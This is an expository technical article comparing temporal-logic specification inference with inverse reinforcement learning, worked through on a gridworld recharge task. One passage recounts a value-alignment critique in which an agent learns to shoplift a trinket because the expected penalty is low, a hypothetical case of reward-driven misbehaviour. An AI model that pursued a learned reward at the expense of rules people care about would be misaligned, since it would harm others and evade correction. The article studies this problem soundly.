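# Learning Intent from Demonstrations: Temporal Logic Specification Inference Compared with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

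## Two ways to describe what a demonstrator wants

In learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a machine learns a task by observing a demonstrator perform it. The demonstrator may be a person guiding a robot arm, a driver, or another program. Some methods record which action the demonstrator took in each situation and repeat it when that situation recurs. Others try to infer the demonstrator's goal, so that the machine can pursue it in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

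Researchers express a demonstrator's goal in one of two forms. The older is a reward function, which assigns numbers to states of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers this function from behaviour. The other is a formula in temporal logic, a language that computer scientists first used to state how programs should behave over time. Temporal logic specification inference finds a formula that the demonstrator seems to have been trying to satisfy.

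### The environment and the recharge task

Both approaches model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. An MDP usually also includes a reward function, but here the reward is unknown, so it is often left out of the definition. A trace is one recorded sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case based only on the current state.

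*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) includes a small task that will serve as the running example. A robot moves over a grid of coloured tiles, one step north, south, east or west at a time. It must reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, and it must never touch a red tile, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile, which is water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it goes to a yellow one.

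*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with wind. On an 8-by-8 grid, the robot has a 1/32 chance at each step of being blown downwards, whatever it was trying to do. In the paper's example, the wind blows it into the water, and it then goes out of its way to visit a brown tile, although a more direct path to the yellow one was open. The detour is odd for a robot that only wants to recharge and avoid lava, but it makes sense if an observer supposes that there is a rule about drying. Both approaches rest on finding a goal that makes sense of the behaviour in this way.

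The task is a toy, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from toys of about this size.

### Rewards, and planning in reverse

A reward function $R$ gives a number to each state, or in some versions to each step. The standard assumption is that the agent tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 3.5 today. Planning runs from reward to behaviour: given the MDP and $R$, find the policy with the highest expected sum. (Reinforcement learning solves the same problem by trial and error.) Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took up the problem in the other direction, which is to extract a reward function from observed,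 optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes: modelling how people and animals learn, and obtaining a reward with which to build an agent that does well in some particular domain.

Why bother with a reward when one could copy the actions? Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered with highway driving. A driver trades off the distance to the car in front, speed, pedestrians, the curb, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently and still did not believe they could write down the weights. Nor would it help to replay a good driver's trajectory, because the traffic is different every time. So they assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features,

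$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 (has the car just hit something? is it in the middle lane?) and the learner has to find the weights $w$. For the recharge robot the features could be "on red", "on yellow" and "is wet", and one would expect a large negative weight on the first and a positive one on the second.

Many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero in every state, which makes every possible demonstration optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that infinitely many rewards remain feasible however many demonstrations the learner receives. IRL methods therefore need a further principle for choosing among the candidates,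 and they differ mostly in which one they adopt. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the demonstrations took place, and it assumes that the features capture what the expert cares about, though performance degrades gradually if they miss a little. A learned reward can therefore produce the right behaviour and still be a poor description of what the demonstrator wanted.

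### Formulas over traces

A specification is a set of acceptable traces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a trace the value 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it is not. So a specification is a sort of reward, but an unusual one because it has only two values, applies to the whole trace, and can depend on anything that happened along the way. The usual reward function instead adds up numbers state by state.

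A specification that only accepts or rejects traces cannot directly express a goal that comes in degrees, such as "run as fast as possible." Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that such a goal can often be recast. If every step of a race carries some chance of losing, an agent whose specification is only "win the race" will run as fast as it can. This works for races, but it is less clear that it works for Abbeel and Ng's driver, who has half a dozen mild preferences and no endpoint to reach.

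Nobody could write a specification by listing its traces: four actions over twenty steps already give about 1.1 trillion action sequences. A formula does the job instead, and its smallest parts are atomic propositions, basic yes-or-no statements about a state such as "the robot is on a red tile". A labelling function $L$ connects them to the MDP by giving, for each state, the set of propositions that are true there. On a plain tile the set is empty. A walk over the grid then turns into a sequence of sets, for instance

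$$\emptyset,\ \{\text{blue}\},\ \emptyset,\ \{\text{brown}\},\ \{\text{yellow}\},$$

and the truth of the formula depends on this sequence and on nothing else about the walk. Somebody has to supply the propositions and the labelling function. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, for example, assume outright that both are known before learning starts.

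Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, combines propositions using "and", "or", "not", "implies" and operators that refer to time. The standard temporal operators refer to the future, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use three that refer to the past.

| Operator | Notation | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| next | $X a$ | $a$ holds at the following step |
| eventually | $F a$ | $a$ holds now or at some later step |
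| always | $G a$ | $a$ holds now and at every later step |
| until | $a\ U\ b$ | $b$ holds at some point, and $a$ holds at every step before that |
| historically | $H a$ | $a$ has held at every step so far |
| once | $P a$ | $a$ has held at least once so far |
| since | $a\ S\ b$ | $b$ has held at some point, and $a$ has held at every step after the latest $b$ |

The first part of the recharge task, reach yellow and avoid red, is $G\,\neg\text{red} \wedge F\,\text{yellow}$ from the point of view of the first step, or $H\,\neg\text{red} \wedge P\,\text{yellow}$ from that of the last. The drying rule takes more work:

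$$H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\ S\ \text{brown})\big).$$

The formula means that, at every step so far, if the robot was on yellow and had ever been on blue, it had visited brown since it was last on blue. The walk above satisfies this. Without the brown tile, the walk would fail because the robot would reach yellow without having dried off after being in the water. A robot that never enters the water satisfies the rule automatically.

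Small changes in wording can change what a formula requires, and a person who reads a learned formula has to notice them. For example, the rule could be rewritten in forward-looking form as "always, if blue, then not yellow until brown", or $G(\text{blue} \Rightarrow (\neg\text{yellow}\ U\ \text{brown}))$. This version differs from the first because "until" requires the robot to eventually reach a brown tile. A robot that recharges, then steps in a puddle and stops there satisfies the first formula but breaks the second.

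Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the yes-or-no propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals and puts time bounds on the operators, so a formula can require a vehicle to slow below a given speed within five seconds. STL also measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates the formula, which restores some of the gradation that a true-or-false result leaves out.

### From a formula to an automaton

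To plan with a formula, software usually translates it into a finite automaton. The automaton has a finite number of internal states, including a start state and some "accepting" states, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and incoming label. It processes a trace one label at a time, and the trace satisfies the specification if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an underwater vehicle that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral. The label sequence "nothing, shipwreck, nothing, fish" takes the automaton from its start state $q_0$ through $q_0, q_1, q_1$ to $q_3$, which is accepting. State $q_1$ means that the vehicle has visited the wreck but not yet the fish.

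The recharge task needs four internal states if an episode ends at the first recharge: dry, wet, done and failed. The automaton starts in dry. A blue tile moves it to wet and a brown tile moves it back. Yellow leads from dry to done, which is the accepting state, but from wet to failed. Red leads to failed from either, and a plain tile changes nothing. (If the robot can carry on after recharging, a fifth state becomes necessary, since it might charge, get wet and charge again.)

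The automaton supplies the memory that the grid position lacks. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe the standard way of joining the two, called the product. Each state of the product is a pair $(s, q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state, and the transition probabilities are

$$P^\times\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

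where $\delta$ is the automaton's transition table. The environment moves as before and the automaton keeps step with it. On an 8-by-8 grid the recharge task gives at most $64 \times 4 = 256$ pairs. Whether the robot may go to yellow now depends only on the current pair, so an ordinary planner can search for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. A reward machine, an automaton that also pays out rewards as it moves, brings the two forms closer still.

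Kasenberg and Scheutz work with infinite traces, as LTL traditionally does. An infinite trace has no final state, so they use a Rabin automaton, which accepts a trace according to which internal states come up infinitely often and which do not. The idea of the product is unchanged, but it can require much more computation because a short formula may translate into a very large automaton. Watanabe and colleagues give this problem as a reason to learn automata directly instead of formulas.

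### Where the comparison came from

In 2016 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark suggested IRL as a route to "value alignment", or getting AI systems to behave as people want. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) objected in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. Part of their objection was broadly ethical, as they thought a record of behaviour captures intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals badly. Two of their objections were technical enough to start a research programme.

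The first was that people cannot easily explain or correct what an IRL system has learned. Arnold and colleagues describe a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. An agent that leaves without paying is sometimes caught and penalized 100. Buying the trinket nets 30, and stealing it nets 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing nets more when that chance is below 30% (ignoring a tiny charge for time spent in the shop). An ordinary reinforcement learner will then learn to steal, and so will an IRL system that learns from it.

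If the demonstrators steal, a formula inferred from their traces would also lead the agent to steal the trinket, and Arnold and colleagues grant that this problem applies to learning by observation in general. Their specific objection to IRL is that the system contains no explicit rule that an instructor could find, dispute and change, so it is hard to retrain by, say, talking to it. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment in which people tried to read or repair a learned reward.

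The second complaint was that a reward function cannot express goals with a complicated order in time, and Arnold and colleagues had a proof of this. Their example has three states in a row. An agent that enters the middle state from the left must exit right, and one that enters from the right must exit left, so a well-behaved agent shuttles back and forth, alternating exits. But any reward over states, actions and next states has an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice in each state. Some rewards, such as the all-zero one, make shuttling optimal as well, but none can make it better than every fixed choice. Arnold and colleagues say a fixed choice fails half the time, but in their own diagram it fails more often. An agent that always exits right comes back from the right and exits right again, so it breaks the second rule on every pass after the first.

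Arnold and colleagues also conceded that a reward could suffice if the state recorded which side the agent had come from. They replied that a state containing the whole history never recurs, so IRL cannot generalise from it, while a state containing only the relevant history requires someone to know what is relevant, which IRL cannot discover. The proof therefore limits what a reward can express over a given set of states, but rewards can still depend on history if the states record it. The product construction above adds history to the state in this way, using the formula to determine what to remember. Arnold and colleagues proposed representing norms explicitly, for example in temporal logic, and learning them by inferring finite automata from behaviour.

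The first methods followed quickly. Programmers had already been mining temporal rules from the logs of deterministic software. Later in 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz applied this idea to agents in MDPs, citing both complaints, and searched for short LTL formulas that fit the demonstrator's behaviour better than they fit random behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues released a probabilistic method in October of that year. Shah and colleagues published theirs in 2018 and extended their evaluation of it to air-combat exercises a year later. Work continues with papers such as *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026), and the earlier criticism is now stated somewhat more strongly. Watanabe and colleagues write that methods which learn rewards or policies are limited to Markovian tasks. Given what Arnold and colleagues conceded, that claim is too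 strong without the qualification "over the states they are given".

If a reward cannot express the task, the learned objective will be wrong. If people cannot read the reward, they cannot tell whether the objective is right. A logical formula could solve the second problem and still be wrong. Suppose the robot happens to stay out of the water in every demonstration. Then "never touch blue" fits the traces as well as the drying rule does, and a learner may return it even though it is false. Does the logical form make the learned intent more accurate, or only easier to inspect?

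## How each method computes its estimate from demonstrations

If the robot stays dry in every demonstration, the way a learner scores candidates determines whether it returns "never touch blue" or the drying rule. Most methods, for both rewards and formulas, score a candidate by how probable the demonstrations would have been if the demonstrator had been pursuing it. Computing that probability requires the traces, the transition probabilities of the MDP, and a demonstrator model, which is an assumption about how a goal produces behaviour. The model has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single mistake would rule out the true goal.

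### Fitting the weights of a reward

Abbeel and Ng had their learner match the expert's average feature counts. The feature count of a trace $\xi$ is the sum of the features over its states, $\phi(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} \phi(s)$. For the recharge robot, that is the number of steps it spent on red, on yellow, and wet. Many mixtures of behaviour have the same averages, though, and matching alone does not choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution over traces with the greatest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. When actions have certain outcomes it takes the form

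$$\Pr(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all traces. Traces with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trace about 2.7 times as probable.

The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average feature count in the demonstrations minus the average count that the current weights predict. Suppose the demonstrator never steps on lava, but a robot with the current weights would do so 0.3 times per trace on average. The gradient for "on red" is then $-0.3$, so the algorithm lowers that weight. One gradient computation gives a correction for every weight, and in a deterministic environment the likelihood has no suboptimal local maxima where the search could get stuck.

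Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted counts in two sweeps, because listing all the traces is infeasible. They sweep backwards from the end of the episode to get the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.

They tested this on taxi routes in Pittsburgh, a much larger problem than a gridworld. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers, fitted them to a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and learned weights for 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the model's most probable route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that always picks the fastest route averaged 72.4%.

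A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied the exponential to single actions instead of whole traces. In their model, the demonstrator in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\,\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,\alpha Q^*(s,b)}},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. This is the Boltzmann demonstrator model. The number $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At $\alpha = 0$ the actions are random, at $\alpha = 1$ an action worth one unit more is 2.7 times as likely, and at $\alpha = 3$ it is 20 times as likely.

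The two models can assign different probabilities to routes even when the demonstrator has no preference among them. If three routes from A to B are equally good and two of them share their first road, maximum entropy gives each route probability 1/3. In the action-level Boltzmann model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the separate route has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues count this against the action-level model because its probabilities depend on the shape of the road network even when the rewards are equal. The practical difference was small on the taxi trips, where the action-level model's most probable routes shared 77.3% of their distance with the real ones.

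Ramachandran and Amir also changed the output to a probability for each reward function given the observations, called the posterior. To compute it, they start from a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before any observation, and multiply it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward function. The prior can encode existing knowledge about the task, such as that most states have rewards near zero or that a few goal states have high ones. Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, it returns the most probable reward function under a prior concentrated near zero. Because the posterior often has several peaks, Ramachandran and Amir recommend using its mean rather than the most probable reward function. They proved that the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the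 posterior.

The program estimates the mean by random sampling. It starts from some reward function, proposes a small change, and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new function's probability to the current one's. After many steps, it averages the functions it has visited. Because each step uses only this ratio, the program doesn't have to compute the normalising constant, which would be hard. Computing $Q^*$ takes the most computation because it requires solving a planning problem. The program therefore keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when the new reward makes it suboptimal.

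### A formula in place of the reward

In their 2017 method, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues kept the maximum-entropy model and changed the feature. In place of a list of state features, they use a single feature of the whole trace, the 0-or-1 value that the formula gives it. With chance in the environment, the model gives a trace a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,\lambda \cdot [\xi \text{ satisfies the formula}]} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

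This is the expression that Ziebart and colleagues use as an approximation for stochastic environments, except that a single weight $\lambda$ replaces their list of weights $w$.

With only one feature, there is no need to search for its weight. Let $p$ be the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the formula and $q$ the chance that random actions satisfy it. Matching the feature average means that, under the model, the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability $p$. Within the set of satisfying traces the exponential is the same for every trace, so their relative probabilities stay as they would be under random actions, and the same goes for the violating traces. The model therefore takes the random distribution and rescales it, so that the satisfying traces together have probability $p$ instead of $q$:

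$$\Pr(\xi) = \Pr_{\text{random}}(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies the formula} \\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(The weight that achieves this is $\lambda = \ln \frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$.)

Of $n$ demonstrations, $np$ satisfy the formula and $n(1-p)$ do not. Multiplying their probabilities gives

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{np} \left(\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)^{n(1-p)} = e^{\,n \,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

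times the probability that random actions would have produced those traces, which is the same for every formula and drops out of the comparison. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from that of random behaviour.

A formula and its negation get the same score, because swapping $p$ with $1-p$ and $q$ with $1-q$ leaves the score unchanged. To distinguish them, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. If all formulas are equally probable in advance, the posterior is then roughly proportional to $e^{\,n\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)}$ when $p \ge q$, and zero otherwise.

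With five demonstrations, the numbers come out as follows.

| Demonstrations that fit | $p$ | $q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ | $e^{5\,\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 312,500,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.63 | 522,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 100,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.68 | 4,500 |
| 5 of 5 (accepts everything) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

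If all five demonstrations satisfy the formula, halving $q$ from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the posterior by $2^5 = 32$. Among formulas that all five satisfy, the tightest therefore has the highest posterior. A tight formula that one demonstration violates still has a posterior about 5 times that of a loose formula that all five satisfy, but with two violations its posterior is lower.

This scoring picks the wrong rule for the robot that stays dry. "Never touch blue" accepts only some of the traces the drying rule accepts, so it has the smaller $q$ and gets the higher score. If its $q$ is half as large, five dry demonstrations favour it by 32 to 1 and ten favour it by about 1,000 to 1, so more demonstrations of the same kind make the learner more confident in a false rule.

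Still, a learner needs some reason to prefer tight formulas, because a formula that permits any behaviour fits every demonstration perfectly. Shah, Kamath and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Their formulas are conjunctions of simple clauses: always avoid this, eventually complete that, do this before that. They have no model of the environment from which to compute $q$, so when a demonstration satisfies a formula with $N$ clauses, they make the formula's likelihood proportional to $2^N$. This amounts to assuming that random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time, so that $q = 2^{-N}$. They compared this with a flat likelihood, which is the same for every formula the demonstration satisfies. In a simulation where an agent visited four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats, the flat likelihood led to simple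 formulas that left out much of the task, and the $2^N$ likelihood came closer to the true specification.

A formula can also be too tight. The tightest specification that fits a set of demonstrations permits only those exact traces, so it forbids everything the demonstrator happened not to do. The 2017 method avoids this only by restricting the list of candidate formulas. Other methods penalise long formulas or use a prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call good priors essential to avoid overfitting but leave open how to set them.

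### Why formulas need a different search

Reward weights vary continuously, and a small change in a weight changes the probabilities only slightly, so a gradient can be computed. This also works when the reward is a neural network with many thousands of weights, as in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), but the search may then stop at a local maximum below the global one.

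The score has no gradient to follow because formulas are discrete. There is nothing halfway between "once" and "since", and replacing one with the other can change $p$ and $q$ a lot. The number of possible formulas also grows exponentially with their length, and evaluating each one can take a lot of computation. Checking whether one trace satisfies a formula is easy, but $q$ depends on all the traces that random actions could produce. Computing $q$ exactly is in general #P-complete, which means it is a counting problem at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

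Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use implications between formulas to reduce the number they must evaluate. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stronger formula's $q$ is no larger, so it scores at least as high and the weaker one needs no evaluation. They arrange the candidates in a lattice, a diagram that runs from "always false" to "always true", with each formula pointing to weaker ones that it implies. The search starts from "always false" and computes $q$ for a formula only if it accepts more demonstrations than each of its immediate predecessors.

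They tried this on the recharge task, having already told the robot to reach yellow and avoid lava. The robot had to infer the missing rule from five demonstrations, choosing among 930 candidates. The search computed $q$ for 172 of them, took about 95 seconds and returned the drying rule exactly. At least one demonstration must have gone through the blue water, because otherwise "never touch blue", which their grammar also generates, would have scored higher.

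| | Maximum-entropy IRL | Bayesian IRL | Specification inference (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | traces, MDP, features | traces, MDP, prior over rewards | traces, MDP, propositions, candidate formulas |
| Demonstrator model | traces with more reward are exponentially more probable | actions with more expected reward are exponentially more probable | satisfying traces are more probable than under random actions |
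| Search | gradient on the weights | random sampling of reward functions | walk through a lattice of formulas |
| Output | one list of weights | a distribution over rewards, usually its mean | the highest-scoring formula |

Shah and colleagues sample formulas at random instead, much as Ramachandran and Amir sample rewards. They drew 10,000 samples per run, which took about 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for fifty. For comparison, they also ran an older algorithm that works through all formulas in order of length. It did not finish within 24 hours once it had to consider five clauses.

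### What happened and what the demonstrator tried

A demonstrator can do everything right and still fail because of the wind. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran into this problem with the earliest of these logic methods, which has no probability model of the demonstrator. They measure how badly a trace breaks a formula by its violation cost:

$$\mathrm{Viol}(\xi) = \min_{N} \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t,$$

where $N$ ranges over the sets of time steps that one could delete from the trace so that the rest satisfies the formula. A robot that touches lava at steps 3 and 4 violates "never touch red" at a cost of $\gamma^3 + \gamma^4$. A plain test of satisfaction would treat it the same as a robot that never leaves the lava.

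A formula explains the demonstrations well if their violation cost is much lower than that of random behaviour. The comparison with random behaviour serves the same purpose as $q$ in the probabilistic score, and it rules out the formula that accepts everything. Kasenberg and Scheutz also want short formulas, so they count the symbols. Their program returns the Pareto-efficient formulas, those for which it has found no alternative that does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. The designer chooses among them, since the method does not weight one aim against the other.

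The method finds its formulas by genetic search. The program evolves a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations, swapping parts between formulas, altering some at random and keeping the best. Kasenberg and Scheutz restricted the search to formulas that begin with "always" and ran it 20 times for each task and each version of the score.

The first task has two states, good and bad, and two actions. "Try" leads to the good state 1% of the time and otherwise to the bad one, while "don't try" always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator wants "always good" and tries at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

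Scoring formulas only on the states visited usually produced "always false", a formula that nothing can satisfy. It appeared in 18 of the 20 runs and was the only efficient solution in most runs. "Always good" appeared in two runs. The two formulas have the same length, and their scores agreed to seven decimal places. From the states alone, a demonstrator who tries and almost always fails looks like one with an impossible goal.

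Kasenberg and Scheutz also built a score from the demonstrator's actions. It forms a policy from the actions observed in each combination of environment state and automaton state, uses random actions where none were observed, and computes that policy's expected violation cost. With this score, "always good" was an efficient solution in all 20 runs. Some runs also returned longer efficient solutions with better scores, such as "always, good now or at the next step", so a designer who cared less about brevity could still have picked the wrong formula.

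In Kasenberg and Scheutz's second task, a robot with a small battery cleans a room, and its specification is roughly "always, keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The search generated this formula but never returned it as an efficient solution under either score, because "always, the room is eventually clean" was shorter and scored better on both. They argue that the simpler formulas may describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same traces. That is fair for this room, but it also means the demonstrations could not distinguish the instruction the demonstrator was following from a different one.

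The room has 77 states, and a complete search took 5.3 hours on average with the state-based score and just over 9 hours with the action-based one. For every candidate, the program has to build an automaton, combine it with the MDP and solve for the cost of random behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could express the goal in both tasks, and that IRL would likely find it faster. They did not run IRL to test this, but their expectation is hard to doubt, because one reward for "good" and one for "clean" would be enough.

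The probabilistic score of 2017 has a similar weakness, because it depends only on whether each trace satisfied the formula. A failed demonstration multiplies the likelihood by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, however hard the demonstrator was trying. The underlying maximum-entropy model also distorts the probabilities of chance events. Say a demonstrator can choose a safe path that always succeeds or a gamble that succeeds half the time, and the weight on success is $\lambda = 5$. The model multiplies the probability of every successful outcome by $e^5$, even when the success was due to luck. The gamble then gets about a third of the total probability, and its success rate under the model is 99% instead of the true 50%.

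Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia corrected this in 2019 by using maximum *causal* entropy, which Ziebart and others had developed for IRL. The demonstrator's choices may now depend only on what has already happened, and chance keeps its true probabilities. If $\xi$ is the trace so far, the method computes

$$Q(a, \xi) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\xi') \mid \xi, a\big], \qquad V(\xi) = \ln \sum_a e^{\,Q(a,\xi)},$$

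working backwards from the end of the episode, where $V$ is $\lambda$ if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The probability of an action is $e^{\,Q(a,\xi) - V(\xi)}$. In the example, the gamble's probability falls to about 8%. This is close to the Boltzmann model, except that $Q^*$ assumes perfect choices after the current one while $Q$ here allows for later mistakes too. The weight $\lambda$ comes from a binary search for the value at which the modelled success rate equals the demonstrated one.

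Because $V$ depends on the whole trace so far, a direct computation would go through a tree of possible histories, which grows exponentially with episode length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia build a binary decision diagram instead, a compressed form of the tree that merges identical branches and skips choices that make no difference. Its size grows at most linearly with episode length. For the full recharge task, the diagram had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

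They tested the method on six demonstrations of the recharge task, on a grid where the robot sometimes slips. In one demonstration, the robot kept slipping and failed to dry off in time. Even so, the true specification had the highest likelihood of the eight they compared, about 160,000 times that of the second-highest, which left out the lava rule.

In a harder test, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used a single failed demonstration. The causal model still gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of "avoid lava", "eventually recharge" or random behaviour. The older model ranked the true task last and put all three specifications below random behaviour. This is good evidence that the correction matters when luck decides the outcome, but they chose the candidate specifications by hand and said that selecting them remained an open problem.

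### From demonstrations to labelled examples

A formula or automaton has no gradient, so in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a substitute function that does have one and compute it with a maximum-entropy planner. The gradient indicates which traces the task should accept or reject to explain the demonstrations better. Their algorithm labels some traces accordingly and passes them to a standard program that finds a small automaton consistent with the labels. The algorithm can then evaluate the new automaton and revise the labels. This turns learning from demonstrations into a series of problems about labelled examples, for which good software already existed.

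The algorithm tries to minimise the joint description length of the task and the demonstrations, as *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) describes it. A complicated task takes more bits to write down, and so do demonstrations that are improbable given the task. The algorithm is therefore less likely to choose a list of the demonstrated traces as the task, because that list would have a long description. Which tasks count as simple depends on the notation. The 2022 paper describes a task by several small automata instead of one large automaton, which biases the search towards tasks that split up neatly.

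All of these methods assume that the trace correctly records what happened, even if the demonstrator slipped or wind pushed the robot off course. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, July 2026) drops this assumption and allows for sensor faults that flip the truth values of up to $k$ propositions in a trace. It groups each recorded trace with all the traces that differ from it by at most $k$ flips, then searches for the shortest formula that fits at least one trace in each group, with a limit on the share of groups the formula may fail to fit.

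They turn this into an optimisation over binary variables and solve it with a general-purpose solver. The groups grow quickly with distance. For a trace of ten steps with two propositions, there are 21 versions within distance 1 and 6,196 within distance 4.

The method uses no MDP and no demonstrator model. It needs negative examples, which are traces that someone has labelled as unacceptable. These serve the same purpose as random behaviour in the other methods, because without them the shortest formula would be one that accepts everything. The method therefore suits an engineer with logs of good and bad runs better than a robot watching a person who only shows it what to do. It also makes no use of the fact that a demonstrator was trying to succeed, since a trace counts as good or bad only because of its label.

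In ten tests with corrupted traces, the method never recovered the true formula exactly. The authors judged its formulas closer to the true ones than those from existing solvers, but it took up to 73 seconds, while an adapted version of the best earlier solver never took more than 6. In one set of tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three out of four cases, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which a controller that never switched the air conditioning on would satisfy.

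## Tasks that depend on what happened earlier

A learner might miss the drying rule because the demonstrations contain too little evidence of it. Arnold and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that no reward over a fixed set of states can express rules of this kind, however good the demonstrations are. The recharge task is small enough that we can work out exactly what goes wrong.

### One tile, two robots

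Suppose the state records only the robot's position. Two robots stand on the same plain tile, $x$, one step from a yellow tile. One walked there over plain tiles, and the wind blew the other into the water on the way. Under the drying rule, the dry robot may go straight to yellow, but the wet one has to visit a brown tile first. But both are in state $x$, and the yellow tile gives each the same reward.

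A penalty on blue tiles doesn't help. It lowers the wet robot's total, but the robot has already paid it by the time it reaches $x$, so it makes no difference to what the robot should do next. To see this in general, let $V_Y$ be the discounted reward that a robot collects after $x$ if it goes straight to yellow, and $V_B$ the reward if it goes by way of brown. If the wet robot reached $x$ after $m$ steps and the dry one after $n$, the detour changes their totals by

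$$\text{wet: } \gamma^m (V_B - V_Y), \qquad \text{dry: } \gamma^n (V_B - V_Y).$$

These always have the same sign, so any reward that makes the wet robot prefer the detour makes the dry robot prefer it too. A reward that also depends on the action and the next state has the same problem, because both robots can take the same steps after $x$.

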